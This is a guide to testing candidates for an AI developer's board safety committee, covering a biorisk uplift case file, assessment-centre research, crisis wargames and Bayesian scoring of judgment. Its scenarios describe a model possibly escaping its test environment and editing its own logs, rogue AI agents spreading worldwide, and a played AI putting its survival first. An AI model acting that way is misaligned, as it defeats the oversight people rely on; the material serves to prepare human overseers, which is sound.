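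The trial's limits could bias its result in either direction. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which real novices would have to find for themselves, and the models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and many never uploaded a picture for the models to examine. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

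The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived partway through it, in August 2025. The result is therefore weak evidence about the models that boards have to judge in late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. A candidate who asks how far the unsuccessful people got has learned something from the trial that she can use on Heron, unlike one who only remembers the headline and tells the panel that "the biggest study found no effect".

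### The file and the timetable

The Heron file contains eight documents:

- a note from the chief executive asking the safety committee to approve the release, which mentions that customers already have the date
- the 11-page trial report, with the interval in an appendix and a line explaining that the testers had switched off Heron's safety filter
- the memo from the head of product
- a sales forecast that puts the cost of delay at $6 million a week
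- the page of the safety policy with the 15-point threshold, which doesn't say whether to apply it to the best estimate or to the top of the interval
- an email from the laboratory supervisor, who thinks that several people "would have got there by the weekend"
- a note from the security team about a new filter that blocks laboratory questions but also refuses about one in 20 harmless questions from biology students, with a final test due on Friday
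- a newspaper report on a rival's launch

The assessors hold back three more documents and hand over each one only if the candidate asks for the information in it. The first is a set of progress records. Of the 15 people who failed with Heron, eight had reached the last step, compared with three of the 19 who failed without it. The second reports a small trial of Calder's previous model, which has been public for a year. Four of 12 novices succeeded with that model, about the same rate as with Heron. The third is a plan for a seven-week trial with 80 people in each group.

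The progress records make Heron look more worrying, and the older trial makes it look less so. The candidate may make only three requests, so she has to decide what matters most. If she asks for something that Calder doesn't have, the assessors tell her and note whether the request was sensible.

The exercise fits into a morning:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9.00 | An assessor explains that the candidate sits on Calder's safety committee and gives her the file. |
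| 9.10–10.40 | She reads the file, makes her requests and writes a one-page note with a decision and her reasons. |
| 10.40–11.10 | She takes a break while two assessors score the note separately. |
| 11.10–11.40 | She presents her decision for five minutes and answers questions. |
| 11.40–12.00 | She talks to the chief executive, played by someone the committee has briefed. |
| 12.00–12.10 | She tells the assessors whether she has changed her decision, and why. |

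The person playing the chief executive applies pressure by complaining about the $6 million and claiming that everyone else on the board has agreed. He also has a relevant new fact to share. The filter test finished early, and the filter blocked 97 of 100 attempts to get laboratory help. The assessors note whether the director relaxes her conditions before or after he mentions the test result.

Before using the file, the committee should try it on five or six experienced people who are not candidates. If they all make the same decision, the finding isn't ambiguous enough and the documents need rewriting. The committee will also need a new case after a few candidates, since earlier candidates may describe it to later ones.

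### Launch, restrict or delay

A candidate could defend any of the three main decisions on this file.

She could justify a launch by arguing that Heron seems to add little to what people can already do with the previous model, and that Calder can switch on the new filter and withdraw access if it sees misuse. She would have to admit that the comparison is based on 12 people and openly address the 15-point threshold, for example by treating the filter as the extra safeguard that the policy requires.

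She might restrict the release by offering Heron to a few dozen vetted customers while the larger trial runs. This limits the harm and brings in some revenue. Candidates are most likely to choose this option because it sounds moderate, but it only postpones the decision if she doesn't know how Calder would vet the customers or what result would justify releasing Heron to everyone else. The assessors should therefore ask about both.

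A delay is reasonable if she thinks the progress records show that people ran out of time, and thinks a determined novice would not. She should say what Calder will do with the seven weeks. Since the larger trial probably won't settle whether the effect is above 15 points, she also needs to say what she would do if it doesn't. "We should wait until we're certain" is a poor reason, because on these numbers Calder might wait for years.

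### Scoring two answers

The first candidate decides to delay. Her note includes this passage:

"I would not release Heron. It nearly doubles the chance that a beginner succeeds, which makes it dangerous, and no amount of revenue justifies that. We should wait until the scientists are sure. I would also like to know who gave customers a date before this committee met, and whether we still have the power to change it."

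The second candidate decides to launch:

"I'd release Heron on time, with the new laboratory filter on. 'Not significant' means 48 people were too few to tell. The trial could overstate Heron's danger, because the filter was off and we lent everyone a laboratory, or understate it, because they had only five days. I worry more that it understates the danger, so I asked for the progress records, and most of those who failed with Heron had nearly succeeded. I'd start the larger trial now. If it puts the effect under 15 points, we can relax the filter. If the filter fails on Friday, I'd hold the launch."

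Assessors might score the two notes as follows:

| Behaviour | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Asks what a test could have missed | 1: takes the result at face value | 5: gives an error in each direction, says which matters more and checks it |
| Says what would change her mind | 1: "sure" could mean anything | 5: names two results and what she would do after each |
| Separates safety from commerce | 3: keeps them apart but refuses to weigh them | 3: keeps them apart but never mentions the cost of delay |
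| Acts without certainty | 2: looks for no step short of stopping the launch | 5: takes a step that Calder can reverse |
| Finds out who is deciding, and when | 5: spots the promised date and asks whether it can still change | 1: assumes that the decision is hers |

The second candidate scores much higher overall, although she launches a model that the first considers dangerous. The first candidate notices something important that the second misses, and a committee that recorded only the total scores would have no record of it.

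### When scores follow the exercise

The scores in the grid may not measure the behaviours they are labelled with. In 1982, Sackett and Dreher examined three management assessment centres and found that a candidate's scores for different behaviours in one exercise tended to be much more alike than her scores for the same behaviour in different exercises. If a behaviour such as holding a position is a stable quality, a candidate who does it well in the presentation should usually do it well in the role-play too.

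Suppose a candidate gets 5 on everything in the role-play, including holding her position, and 2 on everything in the presentation. The committee averages her two scores for holding her position and records a 3.5 for independence, which doesn't match how she behaved in either exercise. If she had done only the role-play, the committee would have recorded a 5 and called her independent.

Critics objected that Sackett and Dreher had used unsuitable methods and unrepresentative centres. In response, *A further examination of the constructs underlying assessment center ratings* presented two new data sets and three studies by other researchers, and exercises predominated in those ratings too. The pattern is now well established, but researchers disagree about its cause.

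One possible cause is that assessors, like interviewers, let a general impression influence every score. The committee can reduce this by having different assessors rate different exercises, so that a strong presentation does not raise the role-play score.

Another possibility is that the scores are accurate and people behave differently in different situations. *The Dimensions Within Exercises Approach*, a thesis from the University of Georgia, sets out this view. A director may question a panel of strangers fiercely but find it painful to disappoint one friendly chief executive. Some researchers therefore want assessors to score performance in each exercise instead of general qualities. According to *The Expert Assessor Perspective on Assessment Center Taxonomies*, the dispute has led to such scoring methods.

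Defenders of the usual method reply that the critics have examined the wrong scores. *Further Evidence for the Validity of Assessment Center Dimensions* notes that the research relies almost entirely on ratings from single exercises, largely because the statistical methods require them. Combining a person's ratings across several exercises may measure the behaviour better than any one exercise does. This is a fair reply for a centre with several exercises, but a committee that runs only one can't combine ratings this way.

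Other evidence supports a middle position. *Exercises and Dimensions are the Currency of Assessment Centers* (Hoffman, Melchers and colleagues, 2011) found in four samples that ratings reflected broad groups of behaviours, the particular exercise and a person's general level of performance. How much each contributed varied widely between centres. *Assessment Center Construct Validity* (Siminovsky) also grouped narrow behaviours into broader ones when reanalysing older data, partly so that each would have more ratings. A committee could similarly merge two of its six behaviours.

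Assessment centre ratings predict job performance to some extent, as the validity figures given earlier show, so assessors can keep using them despite the dispute. But the dispute is a reason to distrust a single score with a label like "independence" and to use more exercises.

A committee can also use the formula for averaging assessors' scores to estimate roughly how many exercises it needs. If scores for the same behaviour in two exercises correlate at only .25 (an illustrative figure), the average of two exercises has a reliability of .40. Three exercises raise it to .50 and four to .57. Adding assessors to the same role-play would not have this effect, because they would all be watching her with the same chief executive on the same morning.

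If a committee has time for only three exercises, it might do better to rate three or four behaviours in all of them than to rate six behaviours in two exercises each. It should also keep the scores from each exercise separate. The people making the appointment learn far more from "She questioned the panel's figures but gave way when the chief executive spoke to her alone" than from a 3.5 for independence, and they can test that specific behaviour again in a longer simulation.

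## Running an AI crisis simulation with a candidate in the room

A candidate who handles a case file well at a quiet desk may handle the same evidence badly in a tense meeting. A simulation tests this by giving her new facts while other people are arguing with her and making her decide before she has had time to think everything through.

Several organisations already run simulations of AI crises, and a committee can borrow a good deal from them. But nearly all are designed to train people or to find gaps in public policy. The published accounts describe what groups discussed and what they wished they had prepared, and none mentions rating an individual player. A committee that used one of these simulations unchanged would learn very little about its candidate.

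### Tabletop exercises and wargames

If players in a tabletop exercise decide to shut down a data centre, their decision doesn't change the next piece of news. In a wargame, someone has to work out whether the shutdown succeeded, and opposing players may take advantage of it.

Organisers use the terms "tabletop exercise" and "wargame" loosely. The AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, calls its simulation a tabletop exercise, but its post seeking people to build an online version is titled *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) "Wargame" fits better because the players' choices change what happens next.

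A wargame is closer to a real board's situation than a tabletop exercise is, because directors face the consequences of their decisions. But two candidates who make different choices in the first ten minutes will soon face different crises, and one crisis may be much easier than the other, which makes the candidates hard to compare. A committee should therefore start from a tabletop exercise, in which everyone gets the same problem, and let the candidate's decisions change only a few details prepared in advance.

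### The exercises RAND has run for officials

The best-documented AI exercises come from RAND, an American policy research organisation. In its "Day After" format, 10 to 16 people play senior officials for two hours, with no preparation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, each with different players, over two months starting in spring 2025.

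The players acted as the committee of senior officials that advises the American president on national security. An expert briefed them on a huge cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and that nobody could trace. A facilitator, playing the National Security Advisor, then led them through their aims, their options and the likely consequences. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide. At the end, the facilitator asked them to look back at their first decisions.

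The players badly wanted to know who was responsible, because the best responses were incompatible. They wanted to prepare for a wider conflict with China if it had attacked, but they needed its help to lock down networks if an AI agent had escaped. They also looked for steps that made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. A director facing an unclear alarm can look for similar steps, so a test should allow for them.

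RAND ran a further 26 games between June 2025 and February 2026, using five scenarios. It used the games to learn about preparation, by collecting the issues, capabilities and response plans that players thought important. None of the games tested the players, not even those using the Business and Civil Society scenario, which sounds closest to a boardroom.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on "Societal Warfare" (2026) covers seven other games, in which former officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers dealt with a Chinese influence campaign. The campaign exploited anger about AI and job losses, and ended in physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to work out who was behind events in time to respond. Notetakers recorded the discussions on a standard template. Assessors should do the same, because it makes sessions easier to compare.

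*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an AI model that the players' own government had backed and funded, for large numbers of cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough.

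Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating whether they had a crisis instead of responding to it. They also had no trustworthy way to evaluate the model themselves, so they had to rely on the developer's possibly biased account of its risks. A non-executive director depends on her company's management in much the same way. A simulation for directors should therefore include a manager who gives an honest but incomplete account, to see whether the candidate finds another source.

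The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis closer to one a safety committee might face. Participants had to interpret ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI laboratory. But they played government bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, so nobody had to decide what the laboratory's own board should do.

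### Exercises that include AI companies

Some simulations do give players a company to run. In *Intelligence Rising*, a strategy game that Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) study, players represent AI developers and states such as the United States and China in a simulated race between them.

The AI Futures Project's exercise assigns an AI company's leadership and its safety team to different players. Others play the American government, China, the press and public, and the AI systems, according to *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the listing for a session in Montréal. Each turn lasts about 30 minutes and covers one to three months. The facilitator plays the rest of the world, settles contested actions and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler recalls playing the AI in a group of about a dozen. Dice determined the AI's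 values, and he had to put its survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

In *The Board's Role in an AI Incident*, published by NACD, Brown (2026) warns that many boards wrongly expect an AI incident to look like a cybersecurity incident. Brown, a director who also advises financial firms on security for Microsoft, recommends exercises that test when staff must alert the board, how the responsible committee decides, and whether the company's documentation is ready. These exercises would be valuable practice for a safety committee, but they would mostly test the company's arrangements. If directors hear about a breach four hours late because nobody knew whom to call, the company needs a better procedure, and the exercise has shown little about the directors.

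Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also been privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's teams discuss a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The planning deals mainly with the political aftermath, particularly educating members of Congress. Curi does not report that directors take part.

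### Turning an exercise into a test

The main change is to have only one candidate in the room. She chairs the safety committee in the exercise, so she can't leave the thinking to others. Trained role-players follow a brief and take the other parts, while two assessors watch without joining in.

This scenario again uses Calder, the fictional developer from the case exercise. It is Friday afternoon, and Calder plans to release a model called Kestrel on Monday. The company's monitoring system has raised an alarm that Kestrel may have reached a computer outside its test environment. Ten of the last 100 alarms of this kind were real. Management has stopped the test that set off the alarm and still wants to launch on Monday. The committee can delay the launch.

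Each role-player gets a page of instructions:

| Role | What they argue | What they say only if the candidate asks |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The launch should go ahead. He is friendly for the first hour and impatient after that. | He has already promised Monday to a large customer. |
| Head of safety | She is uneasy but accepts the plan. The chief executive interrupts her twice, at fixed times. | Kestrel may have been able to edit some of its own logs. |
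| Outside auditor | He answers exactly the question that someone puts to him. | He has never tested the system that records outside connections. |
| Investor director | A delay would damage the next round of funding. | Her fund would accept a week's delay if it knew the reason. |

The role-players need at least one rehearsal, with an assessor standing in for the candidate. They should agree how hard to press and when to stop, so that the chief executive is equally tough on every candidate. If the candidate asks something the instructions don't cover, the role-player should say he doesn't know and will find out.

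The organisers then introduce three injects, the new pieces of information, with the same wording at the same minute for every candidate:

| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The candidate reads a two-page briefing and fills in her first form. |
| 10 | The meeting begins, and the chief executive proposes to keep Monday's launch. |
| 30 | A web-hosting firm reports odd traffic from an internet address that Calder's test machines share with its offices. |
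| 55 | A rival launches a similar model. |
| 75 | Engineers have checked the logs of half the test machines and found no outside connection. |
| 100 | The candidate announces her decision and dictates a minute for the record. |
| 110 | She explains to the assessors each change in her answers. |

The candidate's decisions can change some details. If she pauses the launch at minute 40, the investor director complains about the pause instead of warning against one. But the news from the hosting firm, the rival and the engineers stays the same, so assessors can still compare her with other candidates.

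### What the candidate writes in private

After each inject, the meeting pauses for a minute. Before anyone speaks, the candidate writes down how likely she thinks it is that Kestrel reached an outside system, what she would do now, and what would change her mind. She gives her probability and decision again when the discussion ends, before the next inject.

Without these forms, the assessors would mostly learn what the group decided. If the committee puts the launch on hold, the candidate may have wanted this from the start, or the head of safety may have talked her into it. A nomination committee needs to know which happened because it is appointing only one of these people, whereas RAND's notetakers don't because they are recording which issues came up.

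Comparing the candidate's answers before and after the discussion shows how it changed her judgment. Suppose she first puts the risk at 31% and writes "hold the launch", then afterward writes 20% and "launch". If the assessors' notes show that the auditor revealed something reassuring during the discussion, she may have had a good reason to change her answers. If the chief executive only repeated himself and looked at his watch, she probably gave in to pressure.

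The forms can also show the opposite failure. A candidate may write "hold the launch" and then say nothing while the chief executive sums up in favour of launching on Monday. She would seem firm on paper despite appearing to agree with him in the discussion.

*Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (Scala, 2026), a paper about online influence campaigns, separates confidence, meaning how strong the evidence is, from severity, meaning how much harm would follow if the suspicion were correct. People often confuse the two. Weak evidence may justify urgent monitoring if the suspected harm is very serious, while strong evidence of something minor may need only a note in the file. The same distinction applies to Kestrel. A candidate who writes 60% because an escape would be terrible is rating severity instead of confidence, so the form should have a separate line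 for how bad an escape would be.

Scala also proposes a tabletop exercise to assess how good people's decisions are, how well their confidence matches the evidence, and whether their response is proportionate. This is closer to a test than the RAND games are, although it concerns influence campaigns rather than boards.

The forms make the simulation less realistic. Directors don't fill in forms in real meetings, and writing down a decision may make the candidate think harder or stick to it out of pride. Assessors should use the forms anyway, because without a private record they can't reliably tell her views from everyone else's.

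### How far an inject should move her

Suppose the candidate starts with a 10% estimate that the alarm is real, the share of past alarms that were real. Out of 100 alarms like this one, ten would be real and 90 false.

The hosting firm is more likely to report odd traffic if Kestrel got out, but an employee could also have caused the traffic from the office. If such a report would follow eight in ten real escapes and two in ten false alarms, it is four times as likely when the claim is true. Of the 100 alarms, a report would then follow eight of the 10 real ones and 18 of the 90 false ones. The candidate should therefore raise their estimate of a real escape from 10% to eight out of 26, or about 31%.

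The engineers' check, by contrast, is evidence against an escape. If Kestrel got out, there is an even chance that the traces are in the half of the logs that nobody has read yet. If it didn't, the engineers were bound to find nothing. Four of the eight real escapes would therefore pass the check, along with all 18 false alarms, so the probability of a real escape is four in 22, or about 18%.

This is Bayes' rule, which is easier to apply with odds, the chance that something is true compared with the chance that it isn't. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The report multiplies the odds by four, giving 4 to 9, or 31%. The clean logs then halve them to 2 to 9, or 18%. Statisticians call each multiplier a likelihood ratio.

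The rival's launch has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it is equally likely whether or not Kestrel escaped. It may reasonably change what the candidate wants to do, but it shouldn't change her estimate of the danger. If that estimate falls after the launch, she has let commercial concerns affect her judgment of safety.

### Scoring over-reaction and under-reaction

Assessors can compare how far a candidate moved with how far the evidence should have moved her:

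response = log(her odds after ÷ her odds before) ÷ log(agreed likelihood ratio)

A response of 1 means that she moved by the right amount. Zero means that she ignored the inject, 2 means that she treated it as twice as strong on this scale as it was, and a negative number means that she moved in the wrong direction. (Logarithms put strengthening and weakening evidence on the same scale, so that doubling the odds and halving them count as equal steps.)

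The table shows five invented candidates. To keep it simple, it assumes that the discussions between injects left their estimates unchanged.

| Candidate | Start | After the traffic report | After the rival's launch | After the clean logs | Response to the traffic report | Response to the clean logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 10% | 31% | 31% | 18% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 10% | 15% | 15% | 14% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
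| Carla | 10% | 60% | 60% | 25% | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Dev | 10% | 30% | 20% | 11% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Edith | 2% | 8% | 8% | 4% | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Ben under-reacts to everything and Carla over-reacts, yet they finish at 14% and 25%, fairly close to Amira's 18%. The final figures alone could mislead an assessor into thinking all three had reasoned well. Carla spent 45 minutes believing that an escape was more likely than not, which is long enough for a chair to stop half the company's work. Ben's estimate would hardly have moved even if the danger had been real.

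Dev handles the evidence about Kestrel well but lowers his estimate by a third when a rival launches. Edith starts from a much lower figure than the others and still scores well, because the assessors measure each change from her own previous answer. This way, candidates don't score higher for sharing the assessors' general view of AI. The assessors should still ask Edith why she started at 2% when one past alarm in ten was real, since she needs a reason for disregarding that record.

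Small differences in these scores aren't meaningful, because people think in round numbers. The committee could treat any score between 0.5 and 1.5 as sound. Under that rule, a candidate who started at 10% could finish anywhere from 18% to 47% after the traffic report.

A good candidate may also have a reason to disagree with the agreed ratio. If she learns that Kestrel could edit its logs, she should find clean logs less reassuring. If there was a one in five chance that it had wiped the traces, a clean check would be 60% as likely after a real escape as without one, instead of 50%, and her estimate of the probability of an escape should fall only to 21%. The assessors should hear her explanation before they mark her down, and they should give her credit if she found the problem by questioning the head of safety.

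The formula doesn't work if a candidate writes 0% or 100%, because no evidence can then change her estimate. The assessors should ask whether she really means that nothing could change her mind, and let her correct the figure if she doesn't.

The committee should not score the candidate on whether she correctly guessed whether Kestrel escaped, because the simulation's writers decide that. If she finishes with an 18% estimate that it escaped and the writers choose an ending in which it did, that doesn't make her a worse judge. To test whether her 20% predictions come true about a fifth of the time, the committee would need to ask her many questions about real events.

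The committee should assess a candidate's estimates together with her decisions, because some sensible directors dislike putting numbers on things and someone with a statistics degree may do the calculation in her head. If a candidate says she would hold the launch at any estimate above 25%, she should hold it when her estimate is 31%. If her estimate drops to 18%, she can release the model or wait for the other half of the logs, but she should be able to explain why the lower figure does or doesn't change her decision.

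### Agreeing the strength of an inject beforehand

The score depends entirely on the claim that the traffic report was four times as likely if Kestrel had escaped, so the committee needs to settle this figure before it meets any candidates. Carla's jump to 60% would have been correct if the ratio had been 13.5, and assessors who already liked her could easily persuade themselves that it was that high.

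To set the figure, the committee can show the inject to four or five security specialists who won't meet the candidates. Each specialist privately estimates how often they would see such a report after a real escape and how often after a false alarm. If the ratios of the first estimate to the second range from 2 to 8, the same limits of 18% and 47% follow, and a candidate whose answer falls between them agrees with at least one informed person. If one specialist's ratio is 1 and another's is 30, they are probably interpreting the wording differently, and the committee should rewrite the inject.

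The specialists should also review the injects as a set. If the hosting firm reports the traffic and the head of security later mentions "worrying signs from outside", he may be describing the same report. In that case, the two injects together should change the candidate's view only as much as one report would. An organiser could include such a repetition on purpose, to see whether the candidate asks where the head of security got his information, but an accidental one would make a careful candidate seem to under-react.

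Real directors have to judge for themselves how much a piece of news should worry them, and the assessors want to see how candidates do this. Printing the frequencies in the inject would be an easy way to give every candidate the same figures, but the exercise would then test arithmetic instead of that judgment.

### What a game can be evidence of

Smith and colleagues justify their games as a way to explore a problem when people don't yet know which factors matter or how they are related. A game can show that a group of officials lacked a plan, or that they couldn't choose a response until they knew who had attacked, but it can't show what a real government would do. RAND had 50 players in these four runs, and it intends to run the same scenario many more times before drawing conclusions about the best policies. A committee should therefore be wary of what it concludes about one candidate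 from one afternoon.

A good performance shows that a candidate can do something, such as bring the head of safety back into the conversation and learn that Kestrel may have edited its logs. It is less certain that she would do the same on the job when she was in a hurry to leave. This difference between hypothetical and real choices affects every kind of test.

Some behaviour in a game reflects the scenario more than the player. The four groups in RAND's cyberattack scenario differed widely in experience. One consisted entirely of current or former government officials, including three who had held top posts. Another had no one at that level, and nine of its 12 members were junior analysts. Yet players in all four groups asked who was behind the attack, worried about further attacks and doubted whether the government could shut down the affected systems. Only two groups discussed how the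 public might react.

RAND did not set out to compare experienced players with novices, so this is only weak evidence of how they differ. Still, it suggests that almost anyone will raise certain questions if the story points clearly enough towards them. If every candidate asks whether Kestrel really escaped, the committee learns nothing by giving marks for asking. To identify these easy questions, it can run the simulation with people who aren't candidates and count how many raise each point.

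Half of these trial players should be experienced directors and half should be capable people who have never sat on a board. If the directors do no better, the simulation may be measuring something other than a director's judgment, or years on ordinary boards may not teach people how to handle an AI alarm. The committee can't tell which from the scores alone, but it would know that long experience is no reason to excuse a candidate who does badly.

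### What goes wrong

**Dominant players.** If 16 people shared two hours equally, each would have at most seven and a half minutes to speak, and in practice two or three people will take most of the time. RAND can tolerate this because it is collecting ideas, which are equally useful whoever has them. A committee that put four candidates in one simulation would be rating three of them partly on how the fourth behaved. The committee should test candidates one at a time and leave any interrupting to the chief executive, who has instructions about when to interrupt.

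In a policy exercise, a good facilitator asks the group what it wants to achieve, what its options are and what might follow. A committee chair should ask these questions, so a facilitator who asks them in a test is doing the candidate's job. Small hints are harder to prevent. If the facilitator says "Before we move on, does anyone want to ask about the logs?", candidates will ask about them even if they would not have thought to. The facilitator should hand out the injects, keep time and otherwise stay silent.

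**Changes between runs.** Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and its courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. This is sensible in research, but in a test it would give the fourth candidate a different and probably better exercise than the first. Using dice to decide Kestrel's behaviour would also be unfair, because one candidate could get a model that follows instructions and therefore an easier exercise. The committee should make its improvements during the trial runs, then keep the materials unchanged until it has seen every candidate.

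**The scenario can give away the answer.** In RAND's second turn, the crisis usually gets worse. Experienced players will expect this, and so will anyone whose invitation mentions an "AI crisis simulation". They may stop the launch in the first five minutes because they have guessed what will happen. The invitation should describe only a committee meeting, and some of the evidence should be reassuring, like the clean logs. The committee could also write an opposite scenario, in which the chief executive wants to delay and the evidence suggests the alarm was probably false. A candidate who does well in both has shown more than a preference for caution or speed.

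A simulation takes four role-players, two assessors and an organiser away from their work for half a day, so most committees will want to run only one. But a single scenario may happen to match the candidate's experience, for example if it involves logs and she once managed a data centre. Variety therefore matters, as it does with case exercises. The committee would probably learn more from two one-hour simulations, with different hazards and a different person playing the chief executive in each, than from one two-hour simulation. If there is time for only one and the candidate gives way to the chief executive, the assessors should record that she did so on that occasion, without concluding that she generally gives way.

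## Whether behaviour in a test carries over to a real decision

A candidate may question the auditor carefully and resist the person playing the chief executive, then do neither once she has joined the board. This danger is probably greater for withstanding launch pressure than for reading an ambiguous finding. Reading an ambiguous finding mostly takes skill, and someone who can't follow a trial report will struggle to hide it for 90 minutes. To withstand launch pressure, a director has to want to object and accept the consequences. Those consequences are very small in a simulation, so almost anyone can object there.

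If this is right, a committee should trust a good performance in a case exercise more than one in a simulated argument. The evidence mostly supports this, although case exercises and simulated arguments are less distinct than they look.

### What people can do and what they usually do

Psychologists distinguish between maximum performance, the best a person can do, and typical performance, what they do on an ordinary day. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli proposed a model of the difference in 1988. Suppose a supermarket manager stands beside two cashiers and times them for ten minutes. Ana scans 30 items a minute and Bea scans 26, but the till records for the previous month show that Ana averaged 18 and Bea 24. The manager has learned that Ana can scan faster, but would be wrong to conclude that she serves more customers.

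People are likely to perform at their best when they know someone is assessing them, accept that they should try their hardest, and have to sustain the effort only briefly. All three conditions apply to a candidate in an interview, case exercise or simulation.

In *Working Hard and Working Smart*, Klehe and Anderson tested the 1988 model on 138 people who searched the internet for information. Under maximum-performance conditions, participants put in more effort and kept it up for longer. When everyone is trying hard, differences in effort explain little of the variation in scores, and ability explains more. A test under these conditions therefore helps an employer measure ability, but is less useful for predicting who will still be making an effort in three years.

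Board work calls for both kinds of performance. At a launch meeting, a director knows the decision is important and someone is taking minutes, so she will probably try as hard as she did in the test. But her decision will also depend on how she prepared in the months before, when nobody was scoring her, including whether she read the appendices, visited the testing team and returned the head of safety's call.

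### Skill at reading a finding and willingness to object

The main reason to expect performance on an ambiguous finding to carry over is that it depends on understanding evidence. A candidate who sees that the Heron trial was too small to be reassuring will probably still understand why in two years. Someone who doesn't understand this can't make up for it on the day by trying harder.

The case exercise gave the director eight documents and a quiet desk. A real board might send her 300 pages on a Friday night, with the trial report on page 212. Emotion may also affect how well she reads it. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014) suggests that people in a real dilemma are in a "hot" emotional state, while those who only imagine it are in a "cold" one. It cites an experiment in which people in a hot state took more risks and made poorer use of information.

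A director may also have a reason to misread the report. If she owns shares in the company, she will be glad to hear that a finding was "not significant". Her skill may even help her explain the finding away, because a clever director can think of more reasons to discount an awkward result.

Pressure to approve a launch creates opposite incentives in a test and on a board. In a test, the assessor has the most power over the candidate and will give her a high score for standing up to the actor pressing for the launch. On a board, the person with the most power over her may be the chief executive or the investor who got her the seat. A candidate who always pleases whoever is in charge would therefore oppose the launch in the test but approve it as a director.

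Holding a position takes some skill. Some people give way because they can't think what to say next, and a simulation can show whether a candidate knows how to ask for an adjournment, put a question in writing or win over a colleague during a break. She may not use these skills in a real decision, but without them she will find it hard to object even if she wants to.

Failing the simulation is also more informative than passing it. Imagine 100 candidates, of whom 40 would hold out against a real chief executive and 60 would give way. In the simulation, 38 of the 40 hold out, but so do 42 of the 60, because they have nothing to lose. Of the 20 candidates who give way in the test, 18 would also give way on a board, or 90%. Of the 80 who hold out, only 38 would do so on a board, or 48%, which is barely better than the 40% the committee would have got by picking at random. These figures are invented,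 but the same pattern will appear whenever a test is much easier to pass than the real situation. (A few candidates will fail for an irrelevant reason, such as feeling silly arguing with an actor, so the assessors should ask.)

### What people expect to do and what they do

Several experiments have measured the gap between imagined and real choices. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each and told them that a stranger in another room was due to receive 20 electric shocks. In each of 20 rounds, a participant could pay up to £1 to weaken the next shock, and the full £1 cancelled it. She could keep whatever was left, multiplied by as much as ten. She had met the stranger, felt a mild shock herself, and watched the stranger's hand on a screen after each decision. (The stranger was working with the researchers, who had filmed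 the shocks beforehand.)

Another 26 people read a short description of the same situation and said what they would do. On average, they said they would keep £1.53 of the £20, while the people with real money kept £12.52. Everyone with real money kept some of it, but only 7% of those who read the description said they would.

The comparison has a flaw, because the researchers recruited the first group for a study of economic decisions and asked the second to imagine a psychology experiment. This may have made the first group think about money and the second about ethics, but it seems unlikely to explain an eightfold difference. Of 88 people the researchers surveyed, 74% wrongly expected participants to keep less money when the shocks were real.

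Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012), in *To defy or not to defy*, tested whether people go along with an authority they have reason to distrust, which is closer to a director's problem. A stern, formally dressed experimenter in Amsterdam told each of 149 students about an earlier sensory deprivation study in which the participants had panicked and some had hallucinated, and said he wanted to repeat it with students. He asked each student to write an enthusiastic message persuading friends to take part, without mentioning the ill effects, and then left the room. Students could report the study anonymously to a research committee using forms placed beside a mailbox.

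A separate group of 138 students read a detailed description of this set-up and predicted what they and the average student would do.

| Response | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for the average student | What students did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the message | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refused | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Reported the study | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

If the two groups were alike, at most one in four of the students who expected to defy the experimenter would have done so. They could have stopped at any time without penalty, and they were putting their own friends at risk.

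The students who made the predictions had no job to win, so most of them presumably believed what they wrote. A candidate who says she would stand up to a chief executive may also be sincere and wrong, and an assessor who is excellent at spotting liars would notice nothing wrong. People seem to make this mistake even about a famous experiment. In a study by Mazzocco and colleagues, reported by Neuroscience News, 414 adults read a first-person account of Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, in which 65% of participants obeyed orders to give a man what seemed to be dangerous shocks. The readers predicted much less obedience than that, and less for themselves than for the average person, although the researchers had told half of them the real figure.

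An interview question that 96% of people answer the same way does little to help a committee choose between candidates. "Would you oppose a launch that you thought was unsafe?" is probably such a question. A candidate who replies "I'd like to think so, but I've never had to" shouldn't lose marks, because on this evidence her answer is more accurate than a confident yes.

### Whether the best candidates in a test are the best on the board

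The experiments in Cambridge and Amsterdam show that people in general behave differently when a choice is real. A committee has the narrower question of whether the candidates who do best in a test would also do best on the board. If every candidate were braver in the simulation than on the board by the same amount, their scores would be too high but their ranking would still be correct.

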